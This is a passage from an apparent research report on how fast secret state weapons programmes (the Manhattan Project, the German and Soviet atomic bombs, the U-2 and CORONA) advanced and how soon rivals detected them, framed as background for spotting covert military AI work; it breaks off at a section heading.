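# How Fast Covert Military Technology Programmes Advance and How Visible They Are

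## What counts as a covert programme, and how speed and visibility are measured

A covert programme is a technology project that a state backs while hiding its existence or purpose from rivals, inspectors or the public. Governments have built atomic bombs, spy planes, satellites, germ weapons, ciphers and malicious software this way. Some do so to surprise an enemy or deny it time to prepare a defence, some to conceal that they are breaking a treaty, and some to avoid political debate at home.

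The outcomes vary even more. Some teams had a working device within months, while others had nothing after a decade. Rival spies followed some projects almost from the start, but others stayed hidden for nearly twenty years. This history is newly useful because a government might secretly build or adapt advanced artificial intelligence for its armed forces, and analysts want to know how far such a project could get before anyone noticed. The comparison is awkward because the main physical trace of an AI project is computing hardware rather than a reactor or a test range. It is also of little use without fixed definitions of "secret", "fast" and "visible".

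### What a government hides

Legal scholars call a secret deep when outsiders do not know that anything is being withheld, and shallow when they know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) took this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and turned it into a scale for state secrets. A secret's place on the scale depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

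Weapons programmes tend to sit at one of three points on that scale. At the most secret point, the government hides the programme's existence. The Federation of American Scientists cites Timber Wind, an American project for a nuclear-powered rocket, as an example of a programme whose existence was once classified.

In other cases, outsiders can see the activity but the government lies about its purpose. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the end use as acid filtration. Syria halted deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed, and the IAEA concluded that the country had very likely tried to build a secret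 reactor, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts.

In the least covert programmes, a rival knows what the other side is building and why, and is missing only how far the work has progressed. This was true of the Soviet atomic project for much of its existence. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the United States and its allies made a massive effort to gather intelligence on the project, with its uranium supply among their main interests, and the Soviets used elaborate countermeasures against this effort.

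A programme can move from one end to the other as outsiders learn more, which complicates any claim about when they "found out". For example, someone who noticed the barite orders in 2003 would not have known from them alone that there was a reactor.

The United States has written these gradations into its rules. A special access programme restricts who may see information more tightly than its classification level would normally require. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows this protection when the threat to specific information is exceptional and officials consider normal security insufficient, or when a statute requires it. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists while keeping its details secret, but they may not confirm an unacknowledged one to anyone without authorisation. The Secretary of Defense can also "waive" normal reporting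 to Congress for an unacknowledged programme. The department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) then limits access on each responsible committee to the chair, the ranking member, the staff directors and one security manager, unless the Secretary or the deputy approves more people. The U.S. Code still forbids the Pentagon to start a special access programme until 30 days after the defence committees have received notice of it. The statutory duty to send those committees annual reports ended in December 2021.

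Budgets have the same layers. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's public list of research spending, contains a request for $343.7 billion for 2027, of which $58.7 billion is under the heading "Classified Programs". In 2025 the equivalent figures were $143.3 billion and $35.3 billion. The classified sum has therefore grown by two thirds, although its share of the total has fallen from about 25 to 17 per cent. The Army's list of applied research projects ends with an entry numbered 999999999, for $32.9 million, with no description. The public can see how much money is requested but not what it is for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* explains that $52.4 billion of the Department of the Air Force's request for 2027 will pass through its accounts to other agencies, including secret intelligence programmes. None of these totals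 measures covert programmes alone, since much classified work is on systems whose existence and purpose are public.

### Pace, and the problem of the finishing line

Pace here means the time from the start date, when a government approved and funded the project, to the working prototype, the first device or system shown to do the essential job. Time to deployment, when armed forces can use the technology, is a separate measurement. The start date is based on approval and funding because these can be dated. Scientists have usually worked on an idea for years before then, and counting from the idea would add a different and mostly unknowable amount of time to each case.

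The end of the interval is harder to define. For nuclear weapons, the best-studied example, *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (Hymans, 2010) compares the two markers in common use. The traditional marker is a state's first nuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, uses this marker, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1967. Since the early 1990s, analysts have gradually moved towards an earlier marker, the point at which a state has a "significant quantity" of fissile material, meaning enough plutonium or enriched uranium for one bomb.

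North Korea shows how much a programme's completion date can depend on whether it is judged by intelligence estimates or by tests. In November 1993 US intelligence put the chance that the country already had one or two weapons at better than even, because it believed the North had gathered enough plutonium. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress outright that the North had had one or possibly two since the early 1990s. The first test, in October 2006, yielded between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, the weakest first test by any state (yields under about 6 kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts). A second test in 2009 went somewhat better. Technical documents that North Korea handed over in 2008 reportedly indicate that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. The programme's completion could therefore be dated to the early 1990s, 2006, 2009 or later, but the earliest date relies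 on plutonium that probably did not exist.

India took even longer to get from a first nuclear test to a usable force. Its 1974 test yielded perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, it did not test again until 1998, and it then needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim a usable force. The traditional marker, a first test, does not work for Israel, which has probably had operational weapons since 1973, perhaps since 1967, and has apparently never tested one.

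The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the case for the earlier marker in 1979, arguing that a government able to assemble a weapon within days or hours has one for all practical purposes, because its neighbours would get no useful warning. This is a reasonable way to think about danger but a poor way to date an achievement, and Hymans's objections are hard to answer. Outsiders can rarely see a stockpile growing, so they guess, and politicians can influence their estimates. States also fail to turn material into a weapon more often than the phrase "virtual nuclear weapon state" suggests. Hymans would keep the test as the marker and add an asterisk to military-run programmes, hypothesising that soldiers, who value surprise, are more likely than civilians to skip testing. Of the ten states in the comparison, the two that apparently fielded weapons without a prior test, Israel and Pakistan,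 both had military-run programmes. Ten states is a small sample for a rule, and Hymans calls the finding tentative.

The disagreement continues. Levite and Dalton, in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, quote a former US energy secretary and the current secretary of state, who both described Iran as a "threshold" state, meaning one without a weapon but very close to having one.

A working prototype, as defined here, is closer to Hymans's test than to Wohlstetter's stockpile because it requires a demonstration. Like Hymans's test, this standard is hard to apply to weapons that were never fully tested. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested as a complete weapon, and for a state like Israel the date can only be an estimate. Similar choices about which milestone to use arise outside the nuclear field. An aircraft flies years before a squadron can use it in combat, and software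 may run perfectly on a test bench but fail on its target.

### Visibility, and who is looking

The detection lag measures visibility. It is the time between the start date and the moment when a named outside party had good evidence of the programme. Naming the party matters because observers have very different tools. Intelligence services have human sources (spies, defectors, whistleblowers, careless insiders) and technical intelligence from satellites, intercepted signals and air samples. They also watch the trade in specialised equipment. IAEA inspectors have safeguards, the inspections and accounting they use to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Journalists and the public mostly have leaks and open-source intelligence (tenders, permits, publications and commercial satellite pictures).

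One programme therefore has several detection lags, and they can differ by decades. The Soviet Union did not immediately announce its first nuclear test, but foreign intelligence discovered it quickly. According to Hymans, when Israel and Pakistan brought nuclear weapons into service, American intelligence learned of it very soon afterwards. Israel still does not officially acknowledge its arsenal.

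Visibility depends as much on the stage of the work as on the observer. *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*, a top-secret estimate by the US intelligence agencies from the mid-1960s that the State Department has since published, reports that Soviet concealment had worked best during research and development and less well once a system reached testing. The analysts believed that it had not worked at all for large deployments. They expected new Soviet weapons to have been in development for several years before the West detected them. Pace and visibility therefore have to be read together, because a three-year detection lag leaves seven years of warning on a ten-year project but none on a two-year project.

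Published lags are also provisional. Intelligence services hide their successes, so for any rival with good spies, the published lag is an upper limit on the real one. Historians long knew of three Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. *Project SOLO and Seborers* reports that the identity of a fourth, Oscar Seborer, stayed in FBI investigative files for seven decades, although the bureau had known since 1955 that he had defected to the Soviet bloc.

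### The programmes nobody has found

Researchers can study only the programmes that somebody eventually revealed. The first finding in the 1960s estimate was that if Soviet concealment were complete, American intelligence would not know about it until Moscow chose to reveal it, and that nobody could prove such concealment had not already happened.

For visibility, the effect is to make secrets look leakier than they are. A programme that began in 2010 and will stay hidden until 2040 is absent from every list compiled today, so the long lags are the ones that go missing. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, provides a worked example, though not by intention. Grimes modelled the chance L that an insider has exposed a secret after t years as

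L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where N is the number of people who know and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year. To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved the equation. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people and six years to exposure, gives about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American public health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. A scandal over faulty FBI forensics, with about 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million.

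Because of that sixty-fold spread, the formula gives a programme of 5,000 people an even chance of exposure after 34 years at the lowest rate and after one year at the highest. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people involved, which lowers p and makes secrets look easier to keep. But all three cases are in the sample because they leaked. An equally large secret that an agency has kept for forty years would lower the rate further, but it cannot be included because it is still secret. The model also leaves out discovery from outside, by satellite or inspector, which is how rivals found some of the programmes most important to this report.

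Estimates of pace have a different gap, because cancelled programmes have no completion date. A successful programme can be dated by a test or a first flight, but a project that a ministry quietly cancelled in its fourth year leaves only a file, which may still be closed. Averages of known completion times therefore make covert work look faster than a government starting today should expect. Some bias runs the other way, because outsiders have more time to discover a slow project, and a small team that finished in a year and never told anyone is also missing from the record. The missing failures probably matter more, since a weapon meant to deter has to become known eventually, while hardly anyone has a reason to publicise a failure.

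### The six groups of cases

The cases fall into six groups, chosen so that physical size and speed vary separately. If every large programme were also slow, nobody could tell whether its size or its slowness had exposed it.

The atomic bomb projects of the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1949 include the classic crash programme, which had top priority, ample money, permission to try several technical routes at once, and factories too large to hide from the air. Secret American aircraft and satellites needed far smaller workshops and were often developed very quickly, though two later projects in the group ran into trouble. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, but its buildings could pass for civilian laboratories. Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Syria and Iran hid nuclear programmes from inspectors, and these mostly moved slowly and depended heavily on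 foreign suppliers. British and American cryptography and the Stuxnet computer worm left almost no physical trace, so they are the nearest historical match for secret work on algorithms. The last group, military AI and chip programmes that have already come to light, is closest to the question about AI but has the shortest history.

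## The first atomic bombs: the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939 to 1949

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. By spring 1939 physicists in several countries had realised that this might make a bomb. The hard part was getting the material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, and because it is chemically identical to the rest, a factory has to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative is plutonium, a man-made element that builds up in uranium inside a nuclear reactor and can then be extracted by chemists.

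*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) counts five powers that worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Britain merged its work with the American project, and Japan's effort stayed small. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. Germany had a secret project in its war office by the end of April 1939 but never got a reactor to work.

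### From Roosevelt's approval to the test

The United States government was slow to commit to building a bomb. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after a warning letter from Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard, but the country spent only about $15 million on the work in the next three years. British scientists moved faster. Their MAUD report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible and estimated that a plant able to make ten a year would cost $20 million. The head of the American committee filed his copy without showing it to his scientists, and the findings reached people who would act on them only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, visited the United States.

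On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British results to Roosevelt. The president told him to move as quickly as possible on research and development and said he could find the money, but kept the decision on whether to build factories for himself. The Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), concludes that no single decision created the project. Four dates could be called its beginning.

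| Date | Decision | Months to the test of 16 July 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves research and development | 45 |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt endorses the scientists' finding that a bomb is feasible | 42 |
| 17 September 1942 | The Army puts Leslie Groves in command | 34 |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants and $500 million | 31 |

The earliest date best fits the definition of a start date used here. Counted from then, the programme took three years and nine months. Laboratory work and committees took more than a year of that, and the industrial phase took only two and a half years.

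The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942. The project's first commander delayed buying a site in Tennessee to study the matter further. Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, acted to obtain the site within two days of his appointment and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

From then on this was a crash programme. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. Many more people took part overall, because turnover was high. A fifth of the workers left each month at the construction site for Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945. The usual cost figure of $2.2 billion includes spending after the war. Ord counts $1.83 billion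 up to August 1945, equal to about nine days of American war spending.

In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The test of a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert came about two weeks after that period ended. The cost forecasts were far less accurate, and the American uranium plants cost more than forty times the MAUD figure. Groves could spend more on whichever part was falling behind, which helped keep the project near its schedule but raised its cost.

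### What the parallel routes bought

In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four ways to make bomb material. One was to breed plutonium in reactors. The other three separated uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, by forcing the gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes, or by bending a beam of uranium atoms with magnets. The leaders could not tell which method was most promising, so they recommended pursuing all four at once.

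If a hypothetical project tries three methods, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The project pays for three plants and may need only one, but it finishes as soon as the fastest method succeeds and loses no time restarting after a failure. In October 1942 Groves told the Chicago reactor group that wrong decisions were better than none, and that because time mattered more than money, they should pursue several designs if none stood out.

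In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing under vibration, and sent the other three methods straight to full-scale plants, largely skipping the pilot plants that would have exposed their faults. The Department of Energy's history describes the problems that followed. The magnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute. When the first magnets started up in late 1943, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted their coils, and Groves shut them down. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Builders had meanwhile begun a half-mile-long gas diffusion plant before anyone could make an adequate barrier for it.

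None of the uranium methods was good enough alone. Late in the war, engineers found that each worked best at a different level of enrichment, so they ran them in series and added a fourth method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had developed separately. The duplication therefore helped in a way that nobody had planned.

The waste was still large. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. In hindsight, Groves could have saved most of the money by backing plutonium alone. But in 1942 British scientists doubted that plutonium would work, and the project later found that an unavoidable impurity would make it explode too early in the simplest bomb design. Precisely shaped explosives had to crush the plutonium inward instead, a method called implosion, which was among the hardest problems the project faced. If implosion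 had failed, the project would have had only the uranium bomb.

Haste also led the project to abandon the centrifuge, which turned out to be the best method of enriching uranium. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor changes, and it became about fifty times as efficient as the competing methods.

### Who could see it

By 1945, according to the Department of Energy, only four towns in Tennessee were larger than Oak Ridge, whose plants used a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. The Army could not hide the site from people living nearby, but it hid the site's purpose, even from its own staff, many of whom learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. The project's headcount is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the secret was. Even at its lowest leak rate, Grimes's formula would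 give a secret known to half a million people a more than 90 per cent chance of exposure within three years, but only a small fraction of the half million people on the project knew the secret.

Classified information still leaked constantly. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the project's own security history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which such information reached unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached on "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235", and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes a press report that correctly named and located one of the secret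 towns, identified Robert Oppenheimer as its director and hinted at work on explosives.

The leaks do not seem to have helped Germany or Japan. Evidence on their spying is thin, but Ord finds no sign that it achieved much. A single leak meant little to someone who did not already suspect that a bomb was being built.

Soviet officials did suspect a bomb project, and they had sources. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, about a month before Bush took the same findings to Roosevelt. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also date the first Soviet reports on the British and American efforts to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. By early 1942 several sources had confirmed that the United States was working on a bomb. The Soviet detection lag was therefore at most a few months, on a project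 that took 45 months.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov reached the same conclusion without help from spies. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to a profile by the news site Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and had classified their results, and he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb. Flerov was well placed to notice the gap because he had co-discovered a new form of fission. According to Ptak's third-hand account, Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin recalled that the complete lack of American reaction to that discovery had helped convince the Soviets that secret work was under way.

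The inference worked because the field was small and its leading scientists were well known, so their silence was noticeable. It could not show how far the Americans had got or which methods they were using, and Moscow needed sources inside the project to find out. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of stolen documents totalled about 3,000 pages. That October the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, assured his superior Lavrenty Beria in an urgent letter that his service was still seeking more detail on uranium work abroad.

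The most valuable details came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed on information about implosion, and by October 1945 Moscow had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The project's security officers did not know about the leaks, although one of their agents had spent more than two years undercover as a hotel clerk. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes their internal history, written in 1944, as saying that prompt action had prevented the passing of "any substantial amount" of information.

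### The German project and the fear of it

Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb believed they were racing Germany. Fission was a German discovery, and from the spring of 1940 the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin devoted much of its space to uranium work. But in June 1942, three months before Groves took command, the German leadership decided against a full bomb project. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons. The armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Materials and labour were scarce and were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

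Technical errors slowed the remaining German research. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and German scientists ruled out graphite after a faulty measurement. This left them dependent on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked. The Germans also stacked their uranium in layers until February 1945, when they tried a lattice of separate pieces and came close to a chain reaction, which Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942. Allied troops overran the site weeks after the German test.

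American intelligence did not establish this until late 1944. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, which discusses Vince Houghton's history *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), Joshua Rovner describes how Groves and others explained away evidence that there was no serious German bomb project. German physicists were allowed to publish on subjects that American censors suppressed, and the Americans took this for a deception. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they could not see the intercepts. They changed their minds in November 1944, when Alsos, a unit of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies, found German scientific papers in Strasbourg.

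Flerov had correctly treated missing papers as evidence of a secret project. Groves would not accept continued German publication as evidence that Germany had no bomb project. Rovner considers this mistake reasonable because the Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime, and overlooking a real bomb project would have been far worse than reacting to one that did not exist. The perceived German threat also helped to justify the American crash programme, which continued at full speed after that threat had gone.

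### The Soviet bomb and the value of stolen secrets

The Soviet Union had official nuclear research from 1939 but set it aside when Germany invaded. Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his own scientists and by intelligence reports. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Wilson Center has published a letter in which Kurchatov pleads with Beria for more backing. Stalin expanded the programme immediately after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about six and a half years after the programme began and four years after the expansion. Wellerstein cites estimates that the programme employed about 600,000 people in all.

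The Soviet crash phase took four years, while the American one under Groves took less than three. The Soviets knew that a bomb was possible and had a description of one, but they still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. According to Kurchatov, uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

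Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union differ. OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation (1949-Present)*, a history by the US energy department, puts the saving at "a year or two" and notes that the Soviet device closely resembled the Los Alamos implosion bomb. Ord reports the same range. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than they did. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the stolen data saved any time, because the Soviets checked it so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty.

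The strongest evidence that espionage saved the Soviet programme time comes from early 1943. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. They then learned through espionage that the Allies were building reactors with natural uranium, and almost at once found the lattice arrangement that made this possible. They also learned that such reactors would make plutonium for a bomb. Richard Rhodes, on whose histories Ord relies, estimates that espionage saved two years, mainly because this news would otherwise have reached them in August 1945. But Kurchatov had few people and little uranium in those two years, so he could use only part of the head start.

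The American government also gave some of the information away. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could work, and six days later the Army released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that covered isotope separation and plutonium production but left out implosion. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products stop the chain reaction, but censors deleted it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. It seems sensible to estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years beyond what it gained from public information, but that estimate depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without spies.

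### A finished bomb in the air

The United States found out about the Soviet test within days. A nuclear explosion turns the bomb into a cloud of radioactive particles, which the wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska caught some of them on a paper filter. Fission produces a recognisable mixture of isotopes that decay at different known rates, so chemists could estimate from their proportions when the explosion had taken place. President Truman announced the finding on 23 September. Jackson and colleagues recount that the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, at first refused to believe it.

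The filters could catch this debris only after a bomb had exploded, because design work and reactor construction put no bomb debris into the air. American officials had long known that the Soviets wanted a bomb, but they had no comparable way to measure progress towards one, and air sampling could not warn them before the test.

American officials relied on estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that the intelligence agencies gave 1953 as the most probable date, while Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years and Truman thought they would never build one. In July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still ruled out a bomb before mid-1951.

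Groves consulted the companies that had built his plants and came away more confident of his twenty-year estimate. In May 1945 an official of DuPont, the chemical firm that built Hanford, told him that Soviet workers were so unskilled that they let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June a vice president of Union Carbide said the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant. Other estimates were much closer. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated at least four or five years for a plant like Hanford, assuming that the Soviets had the basic plans. They did have valuable information from spies, and they chose the plutonium route and tested a bomb four years and three months later.

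Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job the same way one did it oneself. Groves could not imagine the Soviets reproducing the 12,000 construction drawings for the diffusion plant, but they did not need such a plant for their first bomb. Espionage does not explain the whole error either. If the spies saved the Soviets one or two years, they would have tested in 1950 or 1951 without that help, still earlier than the agencies predicted.

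### Would a single intelligence chief have done better?

In *The Nuclear Spies* Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because it was centralised, and that the loss of this centralisation explains why the Soviet test of 1949 came as a surprise. During the war Groves controlled atomic intelligence as well as the bomb project, and could send scientists and agents where he wanted them and settle disputes between agencies. After 1945 this system broke up into rival services that did not share their intelligence, and the CIA, founded in 1947, had little authority over the military services.

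All four contributors to the roundtable find this unconvincing. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after an invading army had given them access to German laboratories and scientists. No reorganisation in Washington could have sent an Alsos team into the Soviet Union. Rovner adds that the wartime record was mixed, and that agencies with broader duties may have sensed the truth about Germany months before the team whose only job was to find a German bomb. He also argues that central control would have helped in 1949 only if better estimates had been scattered around the government, but Houghton's own evidence suggests that there were none.

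Better estimates existed outside the intelligence services. Nancy Gallagher notes that several scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Houghton says officials ignored the scientists because they had discredited themselves by campaigning for international control of atomic energy. Gallagher thinks officials shut them out on purpose, because a slow Soviet programme made it easier to argue for keeping the American monopoly. That motive is hard to prove, but in both accounts the government stopped listening to the people best able to judge Soviet physics.

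Nobody can isolate the effect of centralisation from only two cases that also differed in access. McDonnell's explanation needs fewer assumptions, and Groves's record counts against Houghton's remedy. Groves would have been the obvious choice to run a central atomic intelligence service after the war, yet in June 1948 he told magazine readers that the Soviets could not build a bomb in less than a decade, even with the complete American blueprints.

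## Secret American aircraft and satellites: U-2, CORONA, the F-117 and two troubled successors

By 1950 the United States knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, but it knew little about the forces that might deliver one. The Soviets hid their bombers, missiles and weapons plants, and agents, wiretaps and opened mail had largely stopped producing intelligence there. To photograph Soviet territory, the United States secretly developed the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of fighters, and CORONA, the first successful series of spy satellites. Twenty years later the company that built the U-2 also built the F-117, the first combat aircraft designed to be very hard to detect on radar.

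None of these projects needed a factory town like Oak Ridge, and all of them moved quickly. Their development time depends on whether it is measured to the first flight or to a system ready for use.

| Programme | Start | First flight or success | Months | First use or entry into service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | 24 November 1954 | First flight, 4 August 1955 | 8 | First flight over the Soviet Union, 4 July 1956 | 19 |
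| CORONA | 7 February 1958 | First film recovered, 19 August 1960 | 30 | Same mission | 30 |
| Have Blue (test aircraft for the F-117) | 1976 | First flight, 1 December 1977 | Under 24 | Not intended for service | – |
| F-117 | About the end of 1978 | First flight, 18 June 1981 | About 30 | 26 October 1983 | About 58 |

### The U-2: eight months to a first flight

Lockheed offered the U-2 to the Air Force in May 1954, and the Air Force turned it down, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's official history of its spy planes. The design, by the engineer Kelly Johnson, was essentially a glider with a jet engine. A group of government advisers led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, liked it and took it to President Eisenhower, who told the CIA on 24 November to go ahead. He wanted civilians in charge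 because he thought that flights over Russia by uniformed airmen would legally be an act of war.

Johnson had promised Land's group a flying aircraft by August 1955. Five days after the approval he began pulling engineers off other Lockheed projects, though he could not tell their supervisors why, and he worked without a contract until 22 December. The CIA's director could spend money without the usual paperwork, and in February 1955 Richard Bissell, who ran the project, posted a cheque to Johnson's home. A test pilot took off by accident during a high-speed taxi test on 1 August, and the aircraft made its first planned flight on 4 August.

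Johnson designed the U-2 solely to carry a camera above 70,000 feet and left out almost everything that did not serve that purpose. He built the airframe for the gentle manoeuvres of a transport plane rather than the hard turns of a fighter, and bolted on the wings and tail to save weight. The early aircraft had no ejection seat or normal fuel gauge. The rival Bell X-16 design had two engines and an armoured cockpit and could have served the Air Force in several roles, but Bell did not expect to finish a prototype before the spring of 1956.

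Johnson also avoided waiting for a new engine. Pratt & Whitney was already making the J57 for several Air Force aircraft, and officers quietly diverted some to the U-2. Other aircraft had priority for the best version, so the U-2 at first used a heavier, weaker one that kept cutting out at high altitude until the better engines arrived in the spring of 1956.

At the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret workshop, engineers sat within 50 feet of the assembly line. When mechanics hit a problem, the two groups met around a drawing table and usually fixed it within hours, often with a pencilled note on the drawing. The CIA helped by telling Lockheed what the aircraft had to do rather than imposing the Air Force's detailed technical standards. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Lockheed built 20 aircraft under budget, for $18,977,597. That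 figure excludes the engines, which the Air Force supplied, and the cameras.

A first flight is an easy milestone, though. The U-2 reached only 8,000 feet on 4 August. It first climbed to its initial design altitude of 65,600 feet in September, and its pilots first tested the complete system, including the cameras, on eight flights over the United States in April 1956. If a prototype counts as working only when it can do its essential job, the U-2 took nearly 17 months rather than eight.

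The programme also continued despite losses that would have halted many others. A transport plane carrying staff to the test site crashed in November 1955, killing all 14 people aboard, including the project's security officer. Three U-2 pilots died in crashes in 1956, and a fourth aircraft broke up over Arizona that December, though its pilot survived.

### CORONA: twelve failures before the first film

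When Eisenhower approved CORONA, the Air Force already had a satellite programme, WS-117L, which was studying several payloads, including a camera that would scan its own film and radio the pictures to the ground. Land and James Killian, another presidential adviser, doubted that this method would produce good enough pictures with the technology of the time, and thought the whole programme was moving too slowly. They wanted a simpler system that dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule.

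The government split off that part as a crash effort in February 1958 and gave it to Bissell and members of his U-2 team. *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, counts twelve missions that failed because of faults in the rocket, the satellite or the recovery system. A thirteenth worked but carried no film. The next satellite went up on 18 August 1960, and its capsule came back the following day with pictures of 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory.

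The government could tolerate repeated CORONA failures because no pilot was aboard. It also had a pressing reason to continue after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 and Eisenhower banned further flights over the Soviet Union. The first CORONA pictures had a resolution of 40 feet, compared with 5 to 7 feet for later cameras. The managers had accepted a crude system as a stopgap, but it proved so useful that the United States kept improving and launching it until 1972.

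The government could not hide a rocket launch, so it hid what the rocket carried. Before CORONA existed, reporters had already linked its parent programme, WS-117L, to spying, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower had the Air Force pretend to cancel the film-return project and secretly transfer it to the CIA, where it became CORONA. The launches then went ahead publicly under the name Discoverer, with a scientific cover story. The government did not declassify CORONA until 1995, 37 years after approving it, but the early press reports make that a poor guide to how long Moscow was unaware of its purpose.

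### Have Blue and the F-117

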